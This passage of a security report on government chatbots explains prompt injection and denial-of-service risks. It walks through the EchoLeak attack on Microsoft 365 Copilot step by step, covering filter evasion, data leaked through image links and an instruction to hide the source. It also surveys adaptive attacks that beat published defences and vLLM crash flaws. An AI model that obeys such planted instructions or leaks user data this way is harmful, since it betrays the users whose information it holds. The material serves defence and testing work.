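Least privilege is harder to apply to a staff assistant, whose purpose is to search everything its user may read. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, draws on the user's emails, files and chat history. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to steal this information by sending an employee an email. It named the attack EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the steps:

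1. The attacker writes the email as if its instructions were for the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's injection filter does not detect it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The email is long and has sections on many common topics, which makes Copilot likely to retrieve part of it.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and adds it to the web address of an image in its reply.
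4. Copilot normally removes links to outside websites, but it misses an alternative way of writing them in Markdown, a simple formatting language.
5. The browser tries to load the image automatically. The content security policy blocks unknown addresses but allows Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service will fetch any address that a request contains. It contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen information arrives as part of the address.

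The employee does not have to click on anything. The email also contains an instruction for the model not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer identifies the source.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

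It is less clear what customers could have done before the fix. Ravia writes that, to the company's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That would have helped compensate for the flaw, but it would have been a serious drawback for a ministry whose staff need help with letters from the public.

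Willison (2025) argued that this kind of theft is possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A staff assistant needs the private data and often has to read outside text, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove. Reddy and Gujral, who did not reproduce the attack, expect that a strict content security policy would stop the automatic leak, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not. Checkmarx quotes a statement that Google's Gemini does not display images from external addresses.

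A tester can confirm this repair by placing an invented secret in a test mailbox and replacing the model with code that puts the secret into every kind of link and image. If the repair works, nothing will reach the tester's server. The test should monitor requests from the provider's servers as well as from the user's browser, because in ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research assistant, the data was sent directly from the provider's servers, where the user's organisation might not have seen it.

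### Why testers can verify these repairs

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Training a model to ignore injected text is a probabilistic defence. If 300 attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But attackers can invent other kinds of attack, and the result may change when the supplier updates the model.

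Database permissions are deterministic, so if the chatbot's account cannot read the customer table, no wording in the chat box will change that. A tester can check this with one query, and the developers can rerun it automatically after every update. This is why Microsoft advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what those injections can do.

A fixed rule guarantees protection only against what it blocks. EchoLeak got past two fixed rules that worked as written, because the link filter did not cover every way of writing a link and the list of trusted addresses included one that forwarded requests elsewhere. Developers can close such a gap permanently once they know about it, but others may remain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which combined injection with two ordinary web flaws and could steal emails and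 files after one click on a link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records a further leak through a crafted link. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

None of these repairs stops an injection from making the model write a false answer in plain text. A wrong statement about the carer's allowance contains no script, needs no special access and sends no data, so only defences that act on the injection or check the answer can stop it.

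## Defences against prompt injection and how well they hold

Most defences against prompt injection only make it less likely to succeed. Some designs prevent untrusted text from controlling what the service does, even if an injection works.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

How strong a defence looks depends on who attacks it. Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve existing defences against adaptive attacks, some generated by software and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

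| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording that software has optimised against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful replies | 100% |
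| StruQ | Trains the model to treat one part of its input as data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections, including when it uses tools | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Label text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Labels text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret test task | Attacks got past it in every case |
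| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares the tools it tries to use | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools while reading text that contains injections. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of attempts against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Data Sentinel's developers found that it missed almost no attacks.

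On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

These rates do not predict how often attacks would succeed against a public chatbot. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A user of a benefits chatbot learns only whether it answered, although an attacker who can download the same detector can practise on that copy first. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is the best of them. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaking.

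### Wording the system prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the model to keep to its task and ignore instructions in documents. This adds a few tokens to each question and takes a developer very little time. Early on, operators switched off a function with a short instruction, and attackers switched it back on with another.

Longer and more careful wording has done little to change this. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without these prompts. For instance, repeating the user's request at the end does not help if the injected text claims to describe a step that the request requires. Good wording is still worth writing because it helps keep honest users' conversations on topic, but an operator should not count it as a security measure.

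### Guardrails that look for attacks

A guardrail against injection is usually a classifier, a small model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. It receives the user's message, a retrieved document or the draft reply and labels it safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the server sends a standard refusal. Operators like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model.

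Injections are hard to detect because they need not look hostile. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of those that got past the detectors read like routine office procedure, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of ordinary text. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers still think detectors are worth having, because they block some unsophisticated attackers.

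Patil collects further results, but the tests differ too much for the results to be ranked. In one test, simple changes to the characters in a message got past six popular guardrails up to 100% of the time. In another, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers let through 4.4% of attacks, and they also withstood more than 3,000 hours of red teaming. Those classifiers guard against jailbreaking, where the developer can describe the forbidden material in advance, but a benefits chatbot has to recognise requests that are harmless yet outside its purpose, such as writing a school essay.

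Some operators use a classifier to check whether a message is on topic. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that such a classifier makes a single yes-or-no decision about the whole message. If an attacker combines a genuine question about Carer's Allowance with an unrelated request, the classifier may accept both because of the genuine question.

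Guardrails can also check the model's reply. According to Patil, Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial products include checks that compare the reply with the retrieved sources. These should catch a benefit that a user has got the model to invent, since no official page mentions it. However, they would miss a false statement taken from a planted passage or a forged letter, because the reply would agree with its source.

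Every classifier also wrongly flags some legitimate messages. Patil estimates that classifiers that judge a message's meaning do this to 2% to 5% of them. For a service that receives 100,000 legitimate questions a month, that is 2,000 to 5,000 questions.

### CivicShield: seven layers for a government chatbot

Patil's own answer to weak guardrails is to stack them. CivicShield, the framework he proposed in March 2026, has seven layers:

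1. The server limits what each session may access and checks a cryptographic signature on the system prompt.
2. A filter undoes common disguises, such as unusual characters, and looks for known attack phrases.
3. A classifier compares the meaning of each message with known attacks and with ordinary questions about government services.
4. A risk score rises or falls over the whole conversation.
5. A statistical detector looks for conversations with an unusual shape.
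6. Several models from different suppliers check the answers to high-stakes questions.
7. Staff take over when the automated layers are unsure.

The signature in the first layer lets the server detect tampering with the system prompt. It cannot make the model obey that prompt.

The argument for stacking defences is that an attack has to get past every layer. Patil estimates that a gradual attack over many turns has a 30% chance of getting past the third layer, 15% for the fourth, 20% for the fifth and 5% for the staff. Multiplying these gives a 0.045% chance of getting past all four. But this is valid only if the layers fail independently, and Patil acknowledges that three of them depend on understanding the same text, so wording that gets past one may get past the others.

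Patil simulated layers two to five rather than testing a deployed system. He ran 716 hostile and 720 harmless scenarios through the simulation, without an adaptive attacker. The four layers together detected 72.9% of the hostile scenarios. They caught all 70 gradual attacks, which Patil had written himself, but only 47 of the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an independent benchmark.

The results give little support to the multiplication. Of the hostile scenarios, 43.6% were caught only by the classifier in the third layer, 0.3% only by the risk score and 0.1% only by the statistical detector. The difference is partly because most of the hostile scenarios were single messages, so the risk score had no earlier messages to use.

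The headline false alarm rate of 2.9% counts only harmless scenarios that the system would block, and the same rule would block just 29.3% of the hostile ones. The system would flag another 43.6% of the hostile scenarios for closer monitoring but still pass them to the model. Among the harmless scenarios, it blocked none of the 570 single questions but 14% of the 150 longer conversations about government services. Patil had put security-related wording into 40% of those conversations to provoke false alarms, so real users might fare better. Even so, these conversations are the part of the test that most resembles a claimant working through a complicated problem.

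In a follow-up, Patil gave 30 of the undetected requests to TinyLlama, a very small model, which complied with 26. He estimates from this that 23.5% of all the hostile scenarios would have succeeded, and expects a stronger model to refuse many more. The full design would roughly double the computing needed for each question.

### Marking untrusted text and training the model to respect the marks

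Microsoft combines Spotlighting with a carefully worded system prompt and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting's markers add almost no overhead, but on their own they worked no better than prompt wording in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Human competitors in those tests produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting.

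Marks that show where text came from work better if the model has been trained to use them. Developers train models on examples in which instructions conflict, and reward them for following the instruction with more authority. The operator's instructions rank above the user's, and text in a document has no authority. An agency can get this protection by choosing a model trained this way, but it cannot inspect or adjust the training.

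StruQ and MetaSecAlign, the two trained defences in the table above, failed, often because the attacker's text imitated a message from the operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect systems against new ones. Generating fresh attacks throughout training did make those systems more robust, at least against attacks of the same general kind.

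### How well current models resist

Leading developers have since made measurable progress. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that records how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results as of July 2026:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
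|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker was more than twice as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Sol, the most capable of the three variants. Such differences within a product family matter to a public body on a tight budget.

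In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report published with the models, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Mythos 5.2 followed in November (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in a Gray Swan test beat that earlier model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. That test used different numbers of attempts and may have used different attacks, so the fall to 2.0% is not a precise measure of progress.

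How well a model resists prompt injection also depends on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios.

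An agency needs the attack success rate for its own kind of service, and often there isn't one. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents and found that Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use and shown how the rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on the model's connections to other services, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. The Gray Swan benchmark covers indirect injection, so it does not measure how easily someone typing into a public chat box can get a model to break its operator's rules.

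Gray Swan is separate from the developers but works closely with them. Staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes co-wrote a paper describing a large public competition in indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection against AI agents may never be fully solved, according to Patil. The improvement in 2026 is compatible with that, because a success rate of 2% within 15 attempts is low, but an attacker can make far more than 15 attempts on a public chatbot. Schneier on Security calls prevention impossible in the general case, though it notes that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. One reader of the blog objected that this may be true only of models that receive all their text in a single stream of tokens, and that another architecture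 might do better.

Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. Training seems to have made attacks much harder, but a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, so Willison advises against relying on training wherever an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

For that kind of system, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the strict rule that once a model has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can meet this rule with current models, so they propose six designs for assistants with narrower jobs.

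In the simplest design, the action selector, the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions, such as opening a form or giving a helpline number, and never reads the results of those actions. A successful injection can at worst make the model choose the wrong action. A plan-then-execute assistant decides which tools to use before it reads any outside text, so an injection in a document cannot add a step. It can still change the content of a planned step, such as the body of an email.

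The map-reduce design suits large collections of documents. A separate model call reads each document and returns a very limited answer, such as a yes, a number or a category from a fixed list, and ordinary software adds up the results. Consult already labels agreement this way. However, somebody has to choose the categories first, so if no official planning the bus consultation thought of hospital appointments, the count will not include them.

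The dual-model design splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes this furthest by having the assistant write a computer program, a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. Suppose an official asks an assistant to send the consultation timetable to a resident whose email address is in her letter:

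1. The privileged model receives the official's request, but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, finds the address and sends the timetable there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, the software gives the letter to the quarantined model and asks for it.
4. The software stores the reply under a name, such as "address". The privileged model can use that name in its program but never receives the reply itself.
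5. The software sends the timetable to the stored address.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to forward the official's other files, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards them and the quarantined model cannot add one. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

The letter can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. That hardly matters if the document being sent is a public timetable, but it would matter for a case file. Since the program shows where each piece of information came from, the software could ask the official to approve any address taken from a letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such tracing could make human approval more effective, though they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

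CaMeL also limits what the assistant can do. The privileged model has to write the program without knowing what the documents contain, so the design does not suit a task whose next step depends on what a letter asks for. It also does not protect against a hostile user, because the privileged model plans from the user's request. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed a system with a similar aim, FIDES, which tracks how information moves through an assistant and uses fixed rules to block indirect injection.

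### Which designs suit a service that answers questions

CaMeL and plan-then-execute mainly protect actions, so they offer little to a service like GOV.UK Chat, which takes no actions. The sixth design, context minimisation, suits such a service better. In this design, the service removes text from the model's input as soon as it is no longer needed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. The chatbot resembles GOV.UK Chat in that the operator trusts the source documents, the attacker is the user, and a wrong answer has legal consequences. The model uses the question only to find the relevant parts of the leaflet. The service then displays those parts, or a second model call summarises them without receiving the question.

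If the carer asks whether a part-time job will end her allowance, such a service would find the passages on earnings and summarise them. Someone who adds an instruction to insult a minister would get the same summary, because the model that writes it never receives the instruction. The user can still influence which passages the service finds, and so might make the summary leave out an important exception. The service is also less useful to honest users, because the summary cannot take account of details such as the carer's hours or wages.

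A more flexible version records a few facts from the question in a fixed form. The first model call would fill in the benefit, the topic and perhaps the weekly earnings, and the server would accept only a benefit from its list and a number for the earnings. The second call would answer from those entries and the official guidance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar form for a medical chatbot, which should keep most of its usefulness as long as people's symptoms fit the form. Many questions to a government do not fit a form, especially those from people who are unsure which service they need.

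An injection in a typed question usually affects only the attacker's own reply, so an agency may reasonably decide that these restrictions inconvenience honest users too much. The restrictions are easier to justify for uploaded letters, which can harm someone else. If the service took only the date, the amount and the type of benefit from the forged letter, the forger could falsify those entries but could not tell the carer where to send her bank details. The operator would have to leave out a free-text field for "anything else", because it would let the forger's instructions back in.

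## Denial of service through volume, length and cost

A user can bring down a chat service without prompt injection by sending a large number of questions or a few very long ones. The wording of these questions can be harmless, so a guardrail that checks it for attacks would not flag them.

### Why a question costs more than a page view

An official web page is usually the same for everyone, so the server can prepare it once and send a copy to each visitor. Serving another thousand visitors therefore costs almost nothing. A chat service, however, has to produce each reply separately.

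The model can process many input tokens at once, but each token of the reply takes another pass through the whole model. The server keeps intermediate results for every token in memory so the model does not have to recalculate them at each step.

GOV.UK Chat repeats this work for each of its model calls. The input guardrail is one of these calls, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page in the service's developer documentation, so even a question that the guardrail rejects costs money.

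### The price of one request

Suppliers charge for input and output tokens at different rates:

cost of a request = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. Suppose the carer's question, the system prompt and the retrieved passages total 5,000 tokens and the reply is 400 tokens. The input then costs 1 cent and the output 0.4 cents. If the sorting and checking calls add another 0.6 cents, answering the question costs 2 cents in total.

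At 2 cents a question, normal use is cheap. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that about 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat just over 15,000 questions between its soft launch in March and mid-May. Those questions would have cost about $300 in total.

A single request can cost far more if nobody limits its length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's maximum as 922,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens. At the standard prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a request that reaches both limits costs $15.62, as much as 781 of the carer's questions.

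Long conversations also become expensive, because the model reprocesses the history at each turn. If every turn adds 500 tokens, it reprocesses 95,000 tokens over 20 turns, but nearly 2.5 million over 100. Suppliers discount text that the model has recently processed, and for Sonnet 5.5 they charge a tenth of the usual input price. This makes a fixed system prompt much cheaper, but an attacker can avoid the discount by sending new text each time.

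### How many requests are in progress

A service that runs on fixed capacity can only work on so many requests at once. The average number in progress follows from a basic result of queueing theory called Little's law:

requests in progress = arrival rate × average duration

If 5 questions arrive each second and each takes 8 seconds to answer, 40 are in progress at any time. If one question in ten takes 80 seconds instead, because it asks for a very long reply or contains a prompt designed to lengthen the model's computation, the average rises to 15.2 seconds. At the same rate of arrival, 76 questions are then in progress.

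If the service can handle only 50 questions at once, it now finishes about 3.3 a second while 5 arrive. The queue grows by about 100 people a minute, most of whom have asked ordinary questions. A monitor that counts only incoming questions would show nothing unusual.

### How much memory a long input takes

The intermediate results that the server keeps are called the key-value cache. For each token, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its key-value heads. Heads are parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another in different ways. The size of the cache in a standard model is:

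memory per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes 327,680 bytes of memory, so a 100,000-token input needs about 33 GB and the carer's 5,000-token input needs 1.6 GB. If a server has 100 GB free after loading the model, it can hold 61 requests like hers, or three of the 100,000-token requests.

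An agency that runs its own model has to do this calculation when it buys hardware. GOV.UK Chat rents a model that runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, so its supplier manages the memory. Limited memory still affects an agency that rents, through prices, quotas or slow replies.

### Different ways to use up a service

**Request floods** consist of large numbers of ordinary questions. The chat service in the example above can handle 50 requests at once, so it is full at just over 6 questions a second, whereas an attack on a website's network connection may need a huge amount of traffic.

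*Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) records that OpenAI, the GOV.UK Chat team's supplier at the time, limited the number of model calls per minute. The team thought a closed trial was very unlikely to reach the limit, so it decided just to show users an error message if it did. In a deliberate attack or a "viral moment", staff would have to switch the service off by hand, and the team expected the prepaid allowance to run out quickly. The team planned to build a better mechanism before opening the service to the public. By October 2024, according to *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*, the system warned staff when it had used over 80% of the supplier's limit for tokens or requests per minute.

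**Very long inputs** take up memory and reading time. They can arrive as pasted text, an uploaded document or a conversation that never ends.

**Very long outputs** cost five times as much per token as inputs at the prices above, and they take up capacity while the model generates them. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 128,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

**Repeated retrieval or tool calls** multiply the processing needed to answer one question. When an assistant opens a document, the model processes the text again at each later step. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a 500 kB research paper about 125,000. If the model makes five calls with that paper in its input, it processes 625,000 tokens, which cost $1.25 before any discount. Each web search costs another cent. An indirect injection could also trigger repeated calls, for example if two pages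 each contain an instruction to open the other.

**Exhausting a shared quota** can harm agencies that the attacker never contacted. AWS gives the example of three applications that share a quota of 6,000 requests a minute. If they peak at the same time, at 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 requests a minute, they exceed the quota by 1,000 and start to receive errors, even though average daily traffic looks fine. In a government, the three applications might belong to the tax, driving and benefits agencies, and an attack on the tax chatbot could make the benefits chatbot fail. AWS recommends a separate limit for each application, so that one cannot use up the quota the others need.

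Retries can make a quota shortage worse. If the server code repeats every failed call three times without a pause, it sends up to four times as many calls when the quota has run out. The code should wait longer after each failure and stop after a few attempts.

### Denial of wallet

According to OWASP, denial of wallet depends on the same class of vulnerability as an outage. It is harder to notice because, where capacity grows on demand, the usual alarms for slow or failed requests do not go off, and the operator may first learn of the attack from the bill.

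If an agency has $60,000 a year for model use and each question costs 2 cents, it can pay for 3 million questions. A program that asks one question a second would spend $1,728 a day and exhaust the budget in 35 days. It would match GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 questions in just over four hours. If the attacker spread the questions over 1,000 accounts, each would ask fewer than four an hour, about as many as a person with a complicated benefit claim might ask.

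The attacker's messages can be very short. Most of the 5,000 input tokens in the carer's example come from the system prompt and the retrieved passages, which the service adds. Limiting the length of a typed question therefore does little against this attack.

The operator may also learn of the spending late. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, Anthropic reports usage to the marketplace once an hour and the customer pays afterwards. At ten questions a second, an hour's delay costs $720. The server code can react sooner because each model reply includes a count of the tokens used. It can multiply these counts by the price and keep running totals for the whole service and for each user.

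This total also helps to detect attacks. A sudden rise in the cost per question suggests long inputs or tool loops. If the total doubles overnight but the cost per question stays the same, the cause may be a flood of short questions or a news story about the benefit. Someone has to read the questions to find out which.

### What each limit stops

Operators need several limits because each covers only some of these attacks.

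| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input cap | Pasted books, huge uploads and endless conversations | Many short questions |
| Output cap | Very long replies | Many short questions and long inputs |
| Cap on tool calls per question | Loops of searches and page requests | The same work spread over many questions |
| Rate limit per user | One person or program sending too much | Attackers with many accounts or addresses |
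| Global rate limit | More work than the servers or quota can take | One attacker using most of the allowance |
| Timeout | Requests that hold a place for minutes | Large numbers of quick requests |
| Queue with a maximum length | Errors during a short burst | Overload that lasts |
| Spending cap | A bill above the budget | An outage once spending reaches the cap |
| Fallback to ordinary search | Complete loss of the service | Loss of the conversation itself |

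The input cap has to cover everything the model receives, including the conversation history, retrieved passages and text from tools. Anthropic offers a setting that limits how much of a fetched page enters the input. The server must also check the length before the first model call, since even a call that only classifies the question has to process it.

Rate limits should count tokens as well as requests. Under a limit of ten requests a minute, a user who puts 100,000 tokens in each request can still run up $2 a minute in input charges alone. The servers that enforce a limit also need to share a count. *Rate Limiting*, in GOV.UK's developer documentation, describes a limit of six requests a minute from each internet address on pages with forms. The servers that enforce it cannot share their counts, so in theory a sender whose requests are spread evenly over ten servers could make 60 a minute.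 The site's contact form has a limit of one request a minute, which the servers enforce with a shared count.

A timeout of 20 seconds would largely solve the problem in the earlier example. The slow tenth of the questions would stop after 20 seconds instead of 80, leaving 46 in progress, within the service's limit of 50. But the server also has to cancel the model's work. If it only stops waiting, the model may keep writing a reply that nobody will receive, and the operator will pay for it.

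Queues work well for brief surges, such as the minutes after a minister announces a new payment. With 50 places and 8-second replies, the service clears about 6 questions a second, so the last person in a queue of 60 waits roughly 10 seconds. Once the queue is full, the service should send new arrivals to the fallback. If the queue had no limit, people may no longer want the answer by the time it comes.

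Whether the chosen numbers work in practice is a matter for load tests before release.

### When the limits shut people out

Strict limits on the number of questions from each internet address can deny service to legitimate users. People in a library, a hostel or a job centre often share one address, as do many customers of a mobile network. If 20 people in a library each ask a question every two minutes, the service receives 10 a minute from that address. A limit of six questions a minute would block some of these people, probably including some with no other internet connection.

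Counting by account avoids this, but an anonymous service like America.gov has to use less reliable identifiers, such as an IP address or a browser cookie. An attacker can delete a cookie or rent more addresses, which is harder for the people in the library. One compromise is to set a generous limit per address and a tighter one per browser session, and ask for a sign-in only when an address exceeds its limit.

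An input cap raises a similar problem. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, a cap of 2,000 tokens allows about 1,500 words of English, but a claimant writing in another language may reach it after a shorter message. The cap can also block someone who pastes in a long decision letter, and that person is more likely to need help than someone with a one-line question. The service could ask people to choose the relevant part of a long letter, or allow signed-in users a higher cap.

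The spending cap creates the sharpest conflict, because it protects the agency's money but gives the attacker a reliable way to shut down the service. If the agency divides its $60,000 evenly over the year, it can spend $164 a day. The attacker who asks one question a second reaches that amount in under two hours and twenty minutes. If the cap resets at midnight, the service is down from about 2.17 a.m. until the next midnight every day the attack lasts.

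An hourly cap would only shorten each outage. With a cap of just under $7 an hour, the attacker uses up the allowance in the first six minutes, and people who arrive later in the hour get no service. Giving each user a small allowance and reserving part of the budget for accounts with a normal history works better. An official should also be able to raise the cap quickly, since the surge may come from real claimants.

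The fallback for when the chat stops matters as much as where the agency sets the cap. DSIT lists GOV.UK's search and navigation as the alternative routes to the same content. In the private trial, users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing alone, and comparable to search. So for a question like the carer's, a search box with her words already filled in would be a fairly good substitute. It would help less if she did not know which benefit to ask about, because search does not offer follow-up questions. The fallback must not call the model, or it will fail along with the chat, and the search system needs enough capacity for the sudden increase in users.

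### Flaws in model-serving software

Some requests cause an outage by triggering a software flaw rather than by needing too much computation. An agency that runs its own model needs serving software, which receives requests, shares the processors among them and returns the replies. vLLM is a popular open-source program for this. Red Hat builds it into several products, including OpenShift AI, so an agency may be running vLLM without having chosen it.

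The simplest flaws allow one request to use unlimited resources. A single request to vLLM can specify several alternative replies, and until version 0.19.0, released in 2026, the software set no maximum. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the effect of requesting an extremely large number. vLLM copied the request once for each reply before any of the copies reached the scheduler. The copying blocked every other connection and filled the memory until the operating system shut the program down. Adding processors for the model would not have helped, because the crash happened before the model started processing the request.

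vLLM now rejects requests for more than 16,384 replies by default. vLLM's *Security* suggests that operators of public services lower this to a number such as 64 or 128. A service that shows its users one answer could set it to 1.

In August 2026, *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), described a similar flaw that let a single request contain an unlimited list of prompts. It affected versions from 0.19.0, which had fixed the flaw involving the number of replies, until 0.26.0. An attacker could exploit an earlier flaw without logging in by sending a request with an enormous header, the part that comes before the content. According to OSV's *vLLM API endpoints vulnerable to Denial of Service Attacks* (2025), version 0.10.1.1 fixed it.

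Small requests can do the same damage more slowly. vLLM can force a reply into a set format, and it stores each format it receives for reuse. GitLab's *vLLM vulnerable to Denial of Service by abusing xgrammar cache* (2025) describes how a stream of very short requests, each with a new format, could fill the server's memory. A cap on request length would not prevent this, because each request would fall under the limit.

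Someone typing into a government chat box usually cannot exploit these flaws, because the service's server code writes the request to vLLM and sets the number of replies. An attacker could exploit the flaws if that code passes on settings from the browser or if outsiders can reach vLLM directly.

A flaw published in May 2026 was different because ordinary text could trigger it. *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that some models that accept images use special tokens to mark where an image belongs. If a user typed the name of such a token, vLLM treated it as a real marker, looked for an image that did not exist, and crashed. This resembles prompt injection because typed text acted as a control signal. But the mistake was in ordinary code, so the developers could correct it exactly, and they did in version 0.20.0.

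One crash can affect everyone who shares the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a crafted series of requests that stopped the vLLM process running the model and cut off all users until it restarted. Intruder lists 0.24.0 as the fixed version. The requests could arrive through an optional interface that has no login. vLLM's guide says operators should keep this interface on a private network.

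The guide warns that vLLM's API key, which works like a password, does not fully protect the main interface either, because it covers only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can still run the model without the key through one unprotected address and pause it for all users through another. The guide recommends placing a reverse proxy in front of vLLM. This is a server that forwards only requests to approved addresses, and it can also limit the size and rate of requests.

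Operators who cannot update at once may need a compensating control, a safeguard that limits the harm from a flaw without fixing it. For a 2025 flaw in which malformed images or other non-text input crashed vLLM, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) suggests restricting access to trusted users or turning off non-text input. A service that answers only typed questions can turn off non-text input without losing any function.

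Such a measure can be mistaken for a repair. vLLM's developers responded to another 2025 flaw by switching off the affected feature by default, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). The faulty code remained, and an attacker could still crash any server whose operator had switched the feature back on. Versions 0.13.0 and later are not affected. To check such a repair, a tester should turn the feature on in a separate copy of the service, send the malformed request, and confirm that vLLM rejects it while still answering another user's question.

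## Inputs designed to make a model work longer or block its users

A one-line question can lead to a reply of several thousand words, because a model keeps writing until it picks a special end token or reaches the operator's limit. A rate limit counts that question as one request, the same as a greeting. Researchers have looked for short inputs that cause as much computation as possible, and for inputs that block legitimate users by making a guardrail reject harmless questions.

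### Sponge examples

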